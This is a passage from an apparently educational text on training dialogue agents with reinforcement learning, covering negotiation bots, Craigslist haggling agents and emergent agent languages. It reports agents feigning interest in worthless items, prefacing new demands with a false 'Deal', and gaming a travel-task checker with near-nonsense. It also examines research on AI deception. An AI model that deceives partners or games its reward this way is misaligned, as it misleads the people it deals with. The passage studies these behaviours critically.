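As an invented example, suppose the partner has offered a division worth 5 points, and the probability in step 4 is always 0.9. Accepting is then worth $5\times0.9=4.5$. After a counter-offer, three of five simulated endings bring 8 points, one brings 5 and one fails. The average is $0.9\times(8+8+8+5+0)/5\approx5.2$, so the agent makes the counter-offer. But if a real person would also have refused in one of the 8-point endings, the true average is about 3.8, and accepting would have been better. The method therefore depends on how well the simulated partner's refusals match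 those of real people.

Rollouts change what the agent says far more than reinforcement learning does. Lewis and colleagues had each agent rank 2,083 human messages as possible replies in test conversations, then recorded the rank of the message a person had actually sent. Its average rank was 522 for the imitation agent, 518 after reinforcement learning, and 844 for the imitation agent with rollouts.

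### A concession that costs nothing

One of the published dialogues shows an agent with both improvements bargaining with a person over four books, two hats and a ball. The agent gets 5 points for each hat and nothing for the books or the ball. The person gets 1 point for each book, 2 for each hat and 2 for the ball.

The agent opens with "You can have the ball if I can have everything else". The person refuses, saying that the ball "is not going to give me anything". The agent then asks for only the hats and offers the rest. The person accepts, and the agent scores 10 to the person's 6.

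| Division | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's opening demand: all books and hats | 10 | 2 |
| Deal they made: agent takes both hats | 10 | 6 |
| One hat each, everything else to the person | 5 | 8 |
| Everything to the person | 0 | 10 |

The deal is Pareto optimal. The agent already has the maximum score, and the person could gain only by getting a hat, which would take 5 points from the agent. The opening demand was not Pareto optimal, since moving the four books to the person would give the person 4 more points and take none from the agent. There are 30 ways to divide this pile, and the Pareto optimal ones are the last three in the table. Their scores range from 10–6 to 0–10, so Pareto optimality rules out wasted points but not unfair deals.

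Giving up the books looked like a concession and raised the person's share from 2 points to 6, but the agent's own score did not fall.

### What "learnt to deceive" can mean

Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" of agents that showed interest in a worthless item and later conceded it. They concluded that the agents had "learnt to deceive" without any human design, and added that deceit requires a hypothesis about what the other side believes. Facebook's announcement of the work, *Deal or no deal training AI bots to negotiate*, lists the feigned interest among the "intelligent maneuvers" that nobody had programmed.

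The transcripts show that nobody wrote the tactic by hand and that the training objective allows it. The score counts only what the agent ends up with, so a misleading message lowers it only if it spoils the deal. It is less clear that the agent learned the tactic by trying to win, because people use it too. In *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, O'Connor and Carnevale (1997) studied laboratory negotiations that included an issue on which both sides wanted the same outcome. In 28% of them, participants hid or misstated this shared preference to gain an advantage on another issue. Lewis and colleagues describe their workers as generally honest, but an agent trained on thousands of human negotiations could still have picked up the habit of asking for too much. Comparing how often the imitation agent and the improved agents ask for worthless items would help to settle this, but the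 paper does not report those counts.

A simpler explanation is that worthless objects don't change the agent's score, so it has no strong reason to leave them out of a demand. A program that asks for most of the objects and gives up any that the partner contests would have produced the same transcript. Rollouts predict the partner's reply, but no part of the network was built to track what the partner believes about the agent's values.

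It is also unclear whether the feint helped. In another published dialogue, the same type of agent valued a book at 6, a hat at 4 and three balls at 0. It offered the balls in its first message, asked for the book and the hat, and also finished with 10 points to the person's 6.

How much of this matters depends on the definition of deception. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define it as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They deliberately leave open whether an AI system has beliefs or goals. Under this definition, regularly demanding worthless items would count as deception if it misled people, whatever went on inside the network. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a stricter definition, under which the speaker must intentionally cause the listener's decision, and the listener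 must hold a false belief that the speaker does not share.

The stricter definition still refers only to behaviour, so researchers could test for it. In this sense, an agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. A tester could change the value of the books in the agent's input and see whether its opening demand changes. If it doesn't, the demand carries no information about the books, and calling it a lie about them makes little sense. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use a language model to estimate the listener's beliefs after each message and measure how far they are from the truth. In their tests, this measure matched human judgments of deception better than older measures, which mostly applied to single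 statements.

In the hats dialogue, the person who said the ball would bring nothing had a list that valued it at 2 points. If one line of a transcript were enough to prove deception, the case would be stronger against the person than against the agent, which opened with an offer and made no claim about the books. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn against this kind of reading. They compare research on scheming by AI systems with the 1970s attempts to teach apes language, which relied too heavily on anecdotes and on attributing human traits to the animals.

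### Better deals, fewer of them

Lewis and colleagues tested four agents on scenarios the agents had not seen before, first against the imitation agent and then against people on Mechanical Turk. The people believed they were talking to other people, and few seem to have realized they were not.

| Agent | Score against imitation agent | Agreement with imitation agent | Score per deal with people | Agreement with people | Score over all games with people |
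|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 87.9% | 6.2 | 76.5% | 4.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 6.4 | 67.3% | 4.3 |
| Rollouts | 7.3 | 92.9% | 7.1 | 72.1% | 5.2 |
| Both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 8.0 | 57.2% | 4.6 |

Against the imitation agent, each improvement raised the score, and the two together raised it most. Agreements also became more frequent. Hard bargaining did not hurt the score here, because the imitation agent nearly always agreed eventually.

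Every improved agent reached agreement with people less often than the imitation agent did. A failed game scores zero, so the score over all games is roughly the score per deal times the agreement rate. This gives $8.0\times0.572\approx4.6$ for the agent with both improvements and $6.2\times0.765\approx4.7$ for the imitation agent. The combined agent scored almost 2 points more per deal, but its failed negotiations cancelled this advantage. At 8.0 points per deal, it would have needed an agreement rate of about 59% to match the imitation agent. Reinforcement learning alone did worse than imitation because it added only 0.2 points per deal while the agreement rate fell by nine percentage points. Only the agent that used rollouts without reinforcement learning beat the imitation agent over all games.

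This fits badly with the paper's claim that agents trained by reinforcement learning "outperform their supervised counterparts in negotiations with humans". The claim holds if one counts only games that ended in a deal, but that average overstates how well hard bargainers do, because it leaves out the games in which their demands drove the partner away. An agent that insisted on 8 points and got them in half its games would average 8 points per deal but 4 per game.

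Pareto optimality has the same weakness, since it is also measured only over games that end in a deal. Among deals with people, the Pareto optimal share rose from 66.2% for the imitation agent to 82.4% for the combined agent, compared with 76.9% for two people. As a share of all games, however, Pareto optimal deals fell from about 51% to 47%. That share was 56% for the agent with rollouts alone and 62% for pairs of people.

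Facebook announced that its best agent, the combined one, "matched" human negotiators and got better deals about as often as worse ones. It scored slightly more than the people it played, 4.6 to 4.2, but mainly because they did so badly. Both scores were low compared with games between two people, who averaged 6.0 each, or 12 points together. The combined agent and its human partner averaged 8.8 together.

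Reinforcement learning did somewhat better in later experiments. In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2017), two of the original researchers, ran 1,415 more dialogues on Mechanical Turk with a reworked version of the word-by-word agent. It scored 5.30 with imitation alone, 6.01 after reinforcement learning and 6.99 with rollouts, while people scored 6.64. The paper doesn't report agreement rates for these games, so it is hard to tell whether the agents had learned to lose fewer deals. The benefit of rollouts is the firmer result, because rollouts beat imitation in both studies, whereas reinforcement learning lowered scores in the first study and raised them in the second.

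### Two habits learned from the partner

Lewis and colleagues found that many deals failed because the agent kept rephrasing the same demand. People often chose to get no points rather than give in. Conversations with people averaged 7.2 turns for the combined agent and 5.3 for the imitation agent.

The habit makes sense against the partner the agent practised with. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out that about 80% of the human dialogues end in agreement, so a network that imitates them tends to agree however poor the terms. In their example, the partner values the hat at 7, each of three balls at 1 and the two books at nothing. It accepts a deal that gives it only the books, so it scores zero, the same as if it had walked away. The trained agent scores 8. It could also have scored 8 by taking the books and balls and leaving the partner the hat, worth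 7 to the partner. Since the partner accepted the worse deal, the agent had no reason to look for this better one.

An agent can raise its chance of success by repeating a demand. If the partner accepts with probability 0.3 each time, at least one of five attempts will succeed with probability $1-0.7^5\approx0.83$. The score doesn't depend on the number of turns, so taking more turns to repeat the demand doesn't lower it. A person who has refused twice is likely to be annoyed by the third attempt, but a model trained to imitate people has few such conversations to learn from.

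Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, repeated the word-by-word training and got an extreme result. Their agent learned to insist on the hat and the ball until the simulated partner yielded. Its average score rose from 3.75 to 7.61 and its agreement rate from 59% to 86%, but the number of different messages it used across all the test scenarios fell from 109 to 5. In their own games between agents, Yarats and Lewis found exact repetitions in 12% of dialogues with an agent trained in the original way.

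The other habit is to begin a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then propose something different. Yarats and Lewis give the example of a partner who is offered two hats and replies "Okay deal, so I get 3 hats". In the human dialogues, messages that begin with agreement tend to come at the end, and the other side rarely keeps bargaining afterwards, so a network trained on them learns that such an opening ends the conversation. If the agent puts the same opening before a new demand, the simulated partner is likely to stop bargaining and accept the agent's terms. Human partners, who read the whole sentence, found this frustrating.

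Lewis and colleagues attributed this trick to both reinforcement learning and rollouts. In the follow-up, Yarats and Lewis found it only in agents that used rollouts. This is plausible, because rollouts search afresh at every turn for the message that the simulated partner responds to best. The finding also qualifies the success of rollouts with people, because the method that earned the most points was also the one that produced false agreements.

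If the compliant partner causes the stubbornness, training against a tougher one should reduce it. Chawla and colleagues tested this by training one agent in the standard way and then using it as the fixed partner for another. They also ended any conversation that reached 20 messages and gave both sides zero. The second agent had the same selfish reward as the first, but its partner gave way less easily than the imitation partner used to train the first, so it experienced more failed negotiations during training. About 100 people then played against each agent. Negotiations failed 19.8% of the time with the standard agent and 9.7% of the time with the one trained against a tougher partner. The change mainly benefited the people, whose scores rose from 4.70 to 6.18. The agent's own score was 5.90 instead of 5.58, a difference well within the margin of error.

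## Choosing the reward and what it acts on

A tougher practice partner is one way to make an agent less stubborn. Another is to change what the agent earns points for, and Chawla and colleagues tried this as well. They borrowed a formula from economics that describes people who dislike unequal outcomes. If the agent scores $x$ and its partner $y$, the agent's reward is

$$r=x-0.75\,|x-y|.$$

An agent that takes 8 points earns a reward of 7.25 if its partner gets 7, but only 2 if the partner gets nothing. Accepting 4 points when the partner gets 10 earns −0.5, which is worse than the 0 for no deal, so the formula also discourages the agent from conceding too much.

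With this fair reward and the usual compliant training partner, only 5% of the agent's negotiations with people failed, against 20% for the selfish agent. Its human partners averaged 5.72 points, about one more than the selfish agent's partners. The agent itself averaged 5.99, slightly more than the selfish agent. People also liked the fair agents better. The highest joint score, 12.09 points, came from the selfish agent trained against a tough partner, even though its reward didn't count the partner's points. The agent trained with a selfish reward and a fair partner did worst. It failed in 24% of its negotiations with people, probably because it had learned to exploit a considerate opponent.

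Points may also be too narrow a measure. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) measures negotiating power as well as the agent's own gain, and reports that language models' usual strategies often diverge from human preferences.

### One score at the end or one for each message

Bargaining games usually produce a single score at the end. The buyer in *Learning to Sell* (2026), for example, earns its share of the possible gain from trade once a sale closes. Such a reward measures exactly what the agent should achieve, but it doesn't show which message achieved it. The image-guessing bots instead received a reward for each round. This identified the exchanges that helped, but gave no credit to a question that helped only later.

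In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) turn the final score into a score for each message. They label every message the agent sent in finished conversations with the reward that eventually followed. A second network learns to predict this reward from the conversation so far, $s$, and a candidate message, $a$. Its prediction, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, estimates the reward the agent will get if it sends $a$ and then follows its current policy $\pi$. Lewis and colleagues' rollouts estimate much the same thing by simulating the rest of the conversation.

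The agent then practises on single messages. It writes several replies to a recorded conversation, the second network scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Suppose the network predicts a final reward of 0.6 if a seller asks about the buyer's budget and 0.4 if it names its lowest price at once. The question gets the higher score immediately, even though it doesn't change the price offered.

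Jiang and colleagues prove that if the new policy's messages score at least as well on average as the old policy's in every state, its expected reward over whole conversations is at least as high. This training doesn't need anyone to reply to the agent, so a company could train it on logged customer conversations, release the improved agent, collect new logs and repeat. But the predictions are reliable only for the kinds of message the old agent sent. In six negotiation games against a fixed language-model partner, the method outperformed the alternatives the researchers tried.

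### Haggling over real advertisements

The fullest comparison of rewards comes from He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*. To get richer conversations than the division of books, hats and balls had produced, they collected 1,402 Craigslist advertisements for cars, bicycles, furniture and other things. Workers on Mechanical Turk played buyer and seller in 6,682 negotiations. Both saw the advertisement and its listing price, and the buyer also got a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of that price. The conversations averaged 9.2 turns of 15.5 words, about three times as much text as in the books game.

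One pair haggled over a ten-year-old television listed at \$275, for which the buyer's target was \$192. The buyer offered \$150, the seller came down to \$245 with free delivery, and they settled on \$225 delivered. He and colleagues score such a deal by its price alone. If $L$ is the listing price, $t$ the buyer's target and $m$ the midpoint between them, a sale at price $p$ gives

$$u_{\text{buyer}}=\frac{m-p}{m-t},\qquad u_{\text{seller}}=-u_{\text{buyer}}.$$

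Each side scores 1 at its own target, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the other side's target. For the television the midpoint is \$233.50, so \$225 gives the buyer about 0.2 and the seller −0.2. The free delivery doesn't affect either score. Stanford NLP's *CoCoA Collaborative Communicating Agents* reproduces another negotiation over the same television, in which the seller got \$260 by adding a DVD player and some films. An agent with this reward could promise such extras without lowering its score.

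He and colleagues trained agents with three different rewards:

- **Utility** is the agent's own score from the formula above.
- **Fairness** is higher the smaller the gap between the two sides' scores.
- **Length** is the number of messages, so the agent gains by keeping the conversation going.

Under each reward, a negotiation that ended without a deal earned −1. For the utility reward, this makes failure as bad as selling at the buyer's target, so any price between the two targets is better than no deal. If failure earned 0, the agent would earn more by walking away from any price closer to its partner's target than to its own.

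### Separating the move from its wording

He et al. trained one set of agents on words, as Lewis et al. did. A second set learned to choose dialogue acts, short codes for what an utterance does. These agents have three parts.

1. The parser turns the partner's message into a dialogue act by simple rules. The first price anyone mentions becomes a proposal, a different price becomes a counter-offer, and a message that begins with "what" or "when" becomes an inquiry.
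2. The manager, a recurrent network, reads the sequence of acts so far and chooses the next one, including any price.
3. The generator looks up sentences that people wrote for the same act in a similar context, picks one and fills in the price.

The manager chooses among fewer than ten kinds of move. It represents prices on a scale where 1 is the agent's target and 0 is the worst price the agent should accept. For the television's buyer these are \$192 and \$275, so an offer of \$225 becomes 0.60. This scale lets the manager apply what it learns to other items, such as a car or a telephone.

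Reinforcement learning changes only the manager, so the sentences still come from people, however extreme the manager's strategy becomes. But the manager never receives the words themselves, so an apologetic "no, I really can't go below \$50" and a curt "\$50" may give it the same input. It also can't learn to offer free delivery, because no act represents that offer.

All the agents first learned by imitation, then practised for 5,000 dialogues against a fixed partner that had also learned by imitation. Unlike Lewis and colleagues in 2017, the researchers did not mix in further imitation during this stage, so their word-trained agents had less protection against losing their English.

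The word-trained agents became repetitive. The three most common sentences made up 81.6% of everything the utility agent wrote, and 100% for the fairness and length agents. The utility agent nearly always opened with "i can pick it up" and then named its target price. People who chatted with the agents rated how reasonable and human their behaviour was from 1 to 5. The word-trained agents scored 1.7 for utility, 1.8 for fairness and 1.9 for length. The act-trained agents scored 2.8, 3.0 and 3.0, still a little below the 3.3 of the act-based agent trained only by imitation.

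### What a failed sale costs

Human-likeness does not measure how well an agent bargains. Both utility agents reached a utility of 1.00 with people, the value of getting the full target price, but they closed only 31% (words) and 22% (acts) of their negotiations. The 1.00 must cover agreed deals only. If the 69% of negotiations that the word agent failed to close counted as −1, its closed deals would have needed to average about 5.5 to bring the overall figure to 1.00.

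The average reward over all negotiations is therefore the utility per deal times the agreement rate, minus the failure rate. For the act-trained agent, this is $1.00\times0.22-0.78=-0.56$. The table also gives the average if a failed sale earned 0. The third agent in the table chooses its kind of move with a simple model of human dialogues and sets its prices by hand-written rules. It meets the partner halfway and refuses any offer below a fixed limit.

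| Agent | Human-likeness | Utility per deal | Agreement | Average, failure = −1 | Average, failure = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, words | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% | −0.49 | −0.24 |
| Imitation, acts | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Acts with hand-written rules | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| Utility reward, words | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% | −0.38 | 0.31 |
| Utility reward, acts | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% | −0.56 | 0.22 |

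With the penalty that the agents trained on, the rule-based agent comes first, just ahead of the act-based imitator, and the act-trained utility agent comes last. If a failed sale earns 0, the two stubborn agents move to the top. The rule-based agent beats both of them once the penalty for a failed sale exceeds about 0.31. Whether a failed sale is that bad depends on the seller, since losing a buyer matters less to someone with ten other enquiries than to someone who is moving house tomorrow.

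A penalty of −1 for failed games did not teach the agents to compromise. He and colleagues blame a compliant practice partner, the same kind that had made the 2017 agents stubborn. The partner often agreed after a few turns of insistence, so the agent seldom received the penalty, however large it was. Real people became annoyed instead. The same problem arose in the books game, where failed games appear to count as zero. With people, the act-trained utility agent scored 3.3 points and its imitation counterpart scored 5.2.

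Training on dialogue acts thus kept the agents' language natural, but they could still negotiate badly. In one published conversation, a buyer trained on acts with the length reward negotiates for a fitness tracker listed at \$60. It asks for \$36 three times, in natural and varied wording, while the seller comes down to \$50. Then it formally offers \$36, and the seller rejects it.

He and colleagues write that the act-trained agents optimised their rewards, but with people this holds only for the utility of agreed deals. The agent rewarded for longer conversations averaged 11.8 turns, fewer than the 14.0 of the agent trained only by imitation, although it did ask more questions. Training for fairness widened the gap between the two sides' average scores from 0.12 to 0.56. The fairness agent mostly erred in the partner's favour, perhaps because it tended to wait for the other side to name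 a price. The reported gaps may also understate the unfairness because they compare averages. An agent that exploits one partner and gives in completely to the next would count as perfectly fair.

### Moves that the network invents

Researchers have to define new dialogue acts for each game. The Craigslist parser extracts prices, while the parser for the game of dividing items such as books and hats extracts how many of each item each player gets. Zhao and colleagues instead have the network learn its own actions, which they call latent actions.

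Their agent has two parts. The first reads the conversation and picks ten numbers, each between 1 and 20, which allows about ten trillion combinations. The second writes a sentence from those numbers. Both parts learn together by imitating human dialogues, so the numbers come to stand for whatever distinctions help the second part reproduce what people wrote. In the reinforcement stage the second part stays frozen, and the first changes by

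$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,R_t\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z_t\mid c_t),$$

where $c_t$ is the conversation before turn $t$, $z_t$ is the set of ten numbers, and $R_t$ is the discounted reward minus the baseline. This is Williams's rule again with a whole message as the action. An agent that speaks three times, using eight words each time, makes 24 choices if each word is an action but only three if each message is, so it is easier to tell which choice earned the reward.

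Zhao and colleagues compared both levels of training in the books game, against the same simulated partner.

| Agent | Score | Agreement | Perplexity on human messages | Different messages used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, imitation only | 3.75 | 59% | 5.23 | 109 |
| Words, after reward training | 7.61 | 86% | 8.23 | 5 |
| Latent actions, imitation only | 2.65 | 41% | 5.35 | 58 |
| Latent actions, after reward training | 7.27 | 87% | 6.14 | 202 |

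The latent-action agent started from a lower score and ended almost level with the word-trained one, and its range of messages grew instead of collapsing. It got no imitation updates during the reward stage, while the word-trained agent got one for every four reward updates. Its perplexity still rose somewhat. Freezing the part of the model that writes the messages keeps the wording of each move the same, but the agent can still choose moves that people rarely make.

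During pretraining, the researchers added a small penalty that kept the choice of numbers from becoming too certain. Without it, the final score was 4.23 instead of 7.27, because an agent that always picks the same move never discovers a better one. They also tried continuous values in place of whole numbers and got at most 6.67. They suspect the score was lower because the agent chose values that did not appear in the writer's training.

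Zhao and colleagues describe the latent-action agent as asking about preferences, varying its offers and insisting on key objects. Their experiment is good evidence about language but weaker evidence about negotiating skill, because they did not test the agent with people and its partner was the kind that gives in.

The researchers found another loophole in a second task, in which an agent answers travellers' questions and a program checks whether it supplied the requested details. Both kinds of training raised the success rate to about 79%, but the word-trained agent did so by producing strings of train numbers and place names that hardly formed sentences. Its perplexity rose from 3.98 to 17.11, while that of the agent trained with latent actions rose only from 4.05 to 5.22.

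A separate component that chooses the moves is also attractive because large language models already write fluently, and developers often can't or don't want to retrain them. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains a small network to pick one of 11 bargaining strategies for the Craigslist data. A frozen language model then receives a fixed instruction for that strategy and writes the message. A second language model plays the partner, and a third judges the outcome. The reward falls by 0.1 for each turn without a result, whereas He and colleagues' length reward favored longer conversations. In simulated conversations, the planner did better than methods that rely on instructions alone.

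*Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (Li, Lang and colleagues, 2026) builds on latent actions by giving a vision-language model 128 learned codes and training only the part that chooses among them. The model picks a new code for every word or word fragment, so a conversation contains as many choices as before, but each choice has 128 options instead of about 152,000. Across several training methods, a language-model judge scored the results about 4% higher on average than those of ordinary training. The researchers can't say what the codes mean, and Zhao and colleagues' numbers are similarly opaque. By contrast, a developer who dislikes the prices a dialogue-act agent offers can write a rule, as He and colleagues did.

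### Rewards for being good company

Casual conversation has no price or hidden image to score, so Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) wrote a reward by hand in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*. They had trained networks to imitate film subtitles, but when two networks talked to each other they soon got stuck, for instance repeating "See you later" indefinitely. Dull replies are common in the subtitles and fit almost any question, so imitation favours them.

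The reward for a message has three parts.

- **Ease of answering.** The researchers listed eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea". A message earns more the less likely the imitation network is to answer it with one of these.
- **New information.** The program compares the vectors that represent the speaker's last two messages. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, the reward is $-\log c$. Near-repetition with $c=0.9$ earns 0.11, and $c=0.5$ earns 0.69.
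- **Coherence.** A message earns more if it is a likely reply to what came before, and if a second network can easily guess the previous message from it. Without this part, an agent could score well with nonsense that nobody had said before.

Coherence had a weight of 0.5 in the reward, and the other two parts had 0.25 each. Two copies of the network talked to each other in conversations of up to five turns, and policy gradient then trained the network to increase the reward.

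Conversations between the fully trained bots lasted 4.48 turns on average before one of them turned dull or repeated itself, compared with 3.40 for bots trained only for coherence and 2.68 for bots trained without any reward. This is not very strong evidence, because the test for the end of a conversation was based on nearly the same faults that the reward penalised. Better evidence comes from human judges, who preferred the fully trained bots' conversations to those of the coherence-only bots in 72% of cases and judged them worse in 12%. For single replies, the judges preferred the fully trained bots in 40% of cases and the coherence-only bots in 36%, so the improvement was in how the conversation developed.

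The reward also had a gap, because it checked for repetition only against a bot's previous message. Two bots kept asking each other's name and age and answering "Daniel" and "Twelve", without either ever repeating its previous message. Li and colleagues concede that no hand-written reward can cover everything that makes a conversation good, and would have preferred rewards from people. *Learning as Conversation* (2022) found a similar need for balance when training a bot to teach its users about a topic. Rewarding only the amount of information made the bot incoherent, and rewarding only coherence made it uninformative.

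Adding terms to the reward can also fix problems in a game that already has a good score of its own. In *Improving Generative Visual Dialog by Answering Diverse Questions*, Murahari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019) counted how many of the image-guessing questioner's ten questions were different. The average was 6.57 after imitation and 6.70 after joint training, so the distance reward had hardly reduced repetition. One likely reason is that the update rule of Das and colleagues has no baseline. A repeated question barely changes the guess, so it earns a reward near zero, which produces almost no change in the network and doesn't discourage the questioner from asking it again.

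The questioner represents its record of the dialogue as a vector, and Murahari and colleagues first trained it to change that vector's direction from one round to the next. It learned to flip the direction every round and then repeated its questions in alternate rounds. The researchers replaced this with a term based on the vector's length. If $d$ is the difference in length between one round and the next, the training objective gains $d^2/2$ when $d$ is below 0.1 and $d/10-0.005$ otherwise, multiplied by a small weight. Because the term depends directly on the network's internal state, they could use it during imitation as well as in the game. It raised the number of different questions to 7.45 after imitation and 8.19 after joint training. Questions still repeated in alternate rounds in 15% of cases, compared with 22% under plain imitation.

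The questioner's guesses improved, and people found the conversations more consistent, fluent and detailed. Murahari and colleagues had also hoped that more varied questions would teach the answerer more. On questions written by people, however, it ranked the human answer no better than an answerer trained without the new term (mean rank 19.35 versus 19.34).

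## How agents trained on each other drift from human language

An agent that trains with a fixed partner may repeat itself or negotiate badly, but the way its partner interprets English doesn't change. When both agents are trained together, that interpretation can change too, and the two can end up using words with meanings that no person would guess.

### Why any shared code will do

In a signalling game, where a listener has to guess from a message what a speaker saw, every one-to-one code earns the same reward. Suppose a right guess earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If $p(x)$ is how often the speaker sees $x$, $\pi_S(m\mid x)$ the probability that it then sends the message $m$, and $\pi_L(x\mid m)$ the probability that the listener guesses $x$ after hearing $m$, the expected reward is

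$$J=\sum_x p(x)\sum_m \pi_S(m\mid x)\,\pi_L(x\mid m).$$

Suppose both agents swap the words "tree" and "ground" wherever they occur. The sum contains the same terms in a different order, so $J$ doesn't change. The same is true of any other relabelling of the messages that both agents adopt.

A small chance error is enough to start a pair of agents drifting away from English. A speaker that sees $x$ and sends $m$ has an expected reward of $\pi_L(x\mid m)$, which depends only on the listener's current behavior. Suppose, for example, that the listener picks the ground 60% of the time after hearing "tree" and only 55% of the time after hearing "ground". A speaker that wants to point out the ground then does better with "tree", and policy gradient makes that word more likely. The listener then trains on more cases in which "tree" refers to the ground, so its 60% goes up, which makes "tree" an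 even better choice for the speaker. If the listener were fixed, the speaker could still exploit its mistake, but the figure would stay at 60%.

Agents can also settle on messages that carry no information. In the game with two cafés, Arkhangorodsky and colleagues found an equilibrium in which the passenger always says "Starbucks" and the driver always goes there. Half the trips end at the right café, so the average reward is $(1.1-1)/2=0.05$. Neither agent can improve on this alone, because the passenger's message never varies and the driver goes to Starbucks regardless of the message.

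### A world of 64 objects

Das and colleagues tried their question-and-answer game with invented symbols before they turned to photographs. The 64 objects in this toy world combine four shapes, four colours and four styles. Only the answerer sees the object. The questioner has to report two of its attributes in a given order, such as shape and then colour, and only the questioner knows which two. Each bot sends one symbol per turn, and no symbol has a meaning at the start.

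When the answerer had 64 or more symbols, it learned to ignore the question and name the whole object with a single symbol, such as 1 for a filled red square. The questioner only had to remember what each symbol stood for and read off the two attributes it needed. This strategy earned full reward but involved no dialogue. OpenAI saw the same thing in agents that directed each other to landmarks. With a large vocabulary, one symbol came to stand for a whole sentence, such as "red agent, go to blue landmark".

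Das and colleagues therefore cut the vocabularies to three symbols for the questioner and four for the answerer, and gave the bots two rounds of dialogue. Two answers now allowed only $4\times4=16$ combinations, too few to name 64 objects, so the answerer had to take the question into account. The bots soon used X to ask about colour, Y about shape and Z about style. When asked X, the answerer used 1 for purple, 2 for green, 3 for blue and 4 for red. Das and colleagues called this the "automatic emergence of grounded language", meaning language whose symbols refer to things the bots can perceive.

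### What it took to get consistent meanings

In a follow-up, *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017), four of the same five researchers came to a more sceptical conclusion. They kept the 64 objects and the two rounds but trained recurrent networks by policy gradient. Each bot gained 1 point if the questioner reported both attributes correctly and lost 10 if it didn't. The researchers trained the bots on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. The bots could describe new combinations if their language had a separate symbol for each colour and shape, but not if it only had names for familiar objects.

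In all three settings the bots learned to play almost perfectly with the training objects. Their scores on new objects differed widely.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer's memory of earlier rounds | Both attributes right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% | 94.9% |

For comparison, a bot that reported the right attributes but picked their values at random would get both values right about 6% of the time and at least one right about 44% of the time.

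When each bot had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols as a name. Some objects had several names, so both 14 followed by 31 and 40 followed by 1 meant a filled red triangle. The bots had no agreed name for a new object.

Three question symbols and twelve answer symbols were enough for one per attribute and one per value, but the questioner used its first symbol to name a pair of attributes: X for style and shape, Y for colour and shape, Z for colour and style. Its second symbol had no consistent meaning. The answerer could now tell which attributes to report, and it had $12\times12=144$ two-symbol messages for the 16 possible pairs of values. It matched whole messages to pairs of values, so its second symbol meant nothing without the first, and the same symbol stood for different attributes in different tasks. This worked better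 on new objects because the answerer at least responded to the question, but the bots still had no agreed message for a new pair of values.

In the last setting, Kottur and colleagues cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory after each round. The answerer could no longer spread a joint code over two rounds, because it had no record of which round it was in. The questioner had to ask for one attribute at a time, and each symbol acquired a stable meaning. To find the shape and colour of a filled red square, the questioner sent Y and received 2, for square, then sent X and received 4, for red. When the bots failed on new objects, the questions were usually right and the answers wrong, though a wrong answer to a question about colour still named a colour.

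The experiment changed the vocabulary and the memory together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Memory probably mattered, because four symbols still allow 16 two-symbol messages, exactly enough to give each of the 16 pairs of values its own message. The test was also small, since the percentages fit 78 cases (13 new objects with six tasks each), of which the three pairs of bots got 20, 30 and 58 fully right. The differences are still large enough to support the main finding, that bots can score perfectly in training with very different codes. Even the best code was orderly but unlike human language. The symbol 1 meant blue after a question about colour and triangle after a question about shape, and a person would have to learn the code from scratch.

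The more recent *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) gives agents something harder to communicate. A speaker network sees examples of a rule that transforms a grid, for instance by rotating and recolouring it, and sends eight symbols from an alphabet of 32. An executor network sees only those symbols and a new grid, and must apply the rule to it. When the pair practised rules of every length from the start, the speaker drifted towards sending the same message for every rule. The executor learned to ignore the messages, so varying them could no longer earn a reward, and the pair solved only 2.3% of new three-step rules. When training began with single-step rules alone, a constant message did measurably worse than an informative one, so the pair avoided this failure and solved 15.8%.

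### Speakers that start out with English

Agents pretrained on human text start with a working language, but joint training can still damage it. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, measured the damage with human listeners. Their game uses cartoon scenes with two characters, Mike and Jenny, and about six human captions per scene. A speaker and a listener see the same two scenes, but only the speaker knows which is the target. The speaker describes the target, the listener picks a scene, and both earn 1 if the choice is right and −1 if it is wrong.

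The researchers used two kinds of artificial listener. The joint listener learns alongside the speaker. The fixed listener learns from human captions beforehand and doesn't change afterwards. A simple rule selects those captions for having few words in common with the other scene's captions.

Most of the speakers begin as captioning networks, which describe one scene without using the other. Some are then trained with policy gradient on the game reward, which changes the network that writes the sentences. Others learn captioning and the game at the same time. The researchers also proposed a reranker, a speaker that learns only to choose among sentences.

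1. A captioning network, which stays frozen, writes 20 candidate captions for the target.
2. A second network scores each caption in view of both scenes.
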